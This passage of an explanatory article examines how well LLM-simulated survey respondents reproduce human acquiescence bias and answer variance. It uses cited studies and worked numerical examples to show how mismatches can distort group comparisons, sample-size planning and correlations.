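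On an overall similarity score from 0 to 1, the best model, MiniMax M3, reached 0.81. A simple statistical program that copied the answer frequencies and correlations of the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The score doesn't include acquiescence. Of the two best models, M3 is below the human average for acquiescence, at −0.28, and M2.7 is above it, at +0.80, so a researcher who picked a model by its overall score could get one that acquiesces less than people do or one that acquiesces more.

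Newer models haven't closed the gap in overall similarity. The follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*, added models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of 10 product lines, and clearly higher in none.

### Do simulated people differ enough from each other?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared only average acquiescence, not how much it varied between simulated employees. Judging by their other results, it probably varied less than it does between people. For the typical model, the standard deviation of answers to an item was 0.55 times that of people's answers on the work performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the work engagement questionnaire.

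A model can match people's average answer without matching the spread of their answers. Thirty employees rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.07. GPT-5.4 mini played the same people repeatedly and averaged 1.99, but it answered 2 in 552 of 560 cases. If the same happens with acquiescence, everyone the model plays will acquiesce by about the same amount.

Other studies have also found too little variety. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites one in which ChatGPT personas varied less than the social and political groups they represented. In the census study, by contrast, models' answers were spread more evenly than people's, but it gave its models no personas.

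In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), simulated respondents' answers varied much less than people's under every prompt, although they varied more when the prompt included interviews. The models' average ratings were more extreme than people's, not closer to the middle of the scale: they were lower on items that people rated low and higher on items that people rated high. Answers that vary too little can therefore have averages that are either too moderate or too extreme.

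Encouragingly, raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items about change correlated negatively among the employees played by a single model. This held for all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked, with an average correlation of −0.52. According to the earlier equation, the simulated employees therefore differed more in their attitudes than in their acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations across models that weren't playing anyone, so a persona does seem to give a model different attitudes to express, though these may not match the attitudes of real people.

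### Do the right people acquiesce?

The models' answers to "I don't like changes" had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real people they were playing. The models relied instead on one line of the profile, which said how personally relevant the changes at work were. The more relevant the changes were, the less the simulated employee disliked change, with an average correlation of −0.72. Among real employees, the correlation was only −0.14.

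For example, one 29-year-old woman rated the changes 9 out of 10 for relevance and disliked change more than anyone else in the group, giving the statement a 4. Gemini 3 Flash played her 20 times, answering 2 in 19 runs and 1 in the other.

This result covers one item, but it suggests how a model could misrepresent the link between education and acquiescence. It might ignore education, or it might exaggerate a weak tendency among less educated people so that all of them acquiesce.

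Models' answers change with the education of the person they play. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the education in each profile, between secondary and higher, scores for attitudes, engagement and performance moved by an average of 0.33 human standard deviations. Real employees with secondary and university education differed by 0.44 standard deviations. The researchers didn't report whether acquiescence also changed, but the same experiment could show this if they calculated $\hat b$ before and after each swap.

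The human sample would be a poor guide to the right answer, because only 15 of the employees had secondary education. With so few, the two groups would have to differ in acquiescence by about half a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. A larger sample could also be a misleading benchmark, because in Cruz and colleagues' surveys the apparent link between education and agreement depended on whether the panel checked the schooling people reported.

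Short profiles are probably not enough for a model to match individual respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that predicting each employee's answers from their profile was only 1.0% better than predicting them from the answer frequencies of other employees. Matching groups may be more feasible. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of European survey data in which adding the respondent's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But a model can reproduce differences in opinion between groups without reproducing their differences in acquiescence.

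### Biases in the wrong direction

Simulated respondents can also show biases that people wouldn't have in the same survey. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine instruction-tuned models. They asked each question in 12 versions, for instance with typing errors, an added middle option or the answers in reverse order. Each model answered each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The experiment used no personas and didn't test acquiescence.

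All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000% (Llama 3.1 8B). Larger models were generally more stable. After the order was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an identical distribution of answers on 69% of the questions, while the smallest Llama model did so on none.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models' preference for the last options with the way people favour the last options in a spoken interview. But people who read the options tend to favour the first ones, so in a silicon sample meant to replace an online survey, the bias would be in the wrong direction. If the scale ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the bias would also look like nay-saying and could hide acquiescence. Adding a middle option moved the answers of several of the larger models towards the centre on scales of every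 length. People are known to do this too, but the size of the effect may still differ, as the employee study's 38% of midpoint answers shows.

### What a mismatch does to a study

Suppose a researcher simulates 500 people with secondary education and 500 with a university degree to compare their views on defence spending. Both groups have a true average of 3.0 on a five-point scale, but the model gives them different amounts of acquiescence, 0.4 and 0.1. The formula $\theta + b(1-2p)$ gives these scores:

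| Questionnaire | Secondary education | University degree | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forward-keyed items | 3.40 | 3.10 | 0.30 |
| 7 forward-keyed, 3 reverse-keyed | 3.16 | 3.04 | 0.12 |
| 5 of each | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

When all the items are forward-keyed, less educated people appear to support defence spending more, even though the education groups don't differ in opinion. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference is about eight times its standard error. Simulating more people would only make the false result look more certain.

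Too little variety makes the problem worse. If real people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, a gap of 0.3 is half a standard deviation, but it becomes a full standard deviation if the simulated people vary half as much. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a real study would then recruit about 17 people per group, when detecting the same gap among real people takes about 64.

The opposite mistake is to miss a bias that real people have. Suppose the real groups have biases of 0.4 and 0.1, and the model gives everyone 0.25. Its average is right, and the trial run with forward-keyed items gives both groups a score of 3.25, so the researcher sees no problem. In the real survey, the researcher then finds a difference of 0.3 that has nothing to do with opinions.

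Missing variation in acquiescence can also distort correlations. For example, two unrelated opinions might each have a variance of 0.3 between people and be measured only with forward-keyed items. If acquiescence has a variance of 0.1, it adds 0.1 to the variance of each score and to their covariance. Ignoring noise, the scores correlate at 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, among real people, but at zero among simulated people who all acquiesce equally. In a trial run with simulated people, the two scales would appear to measure separate things, but in the real survey the opinions would look related.
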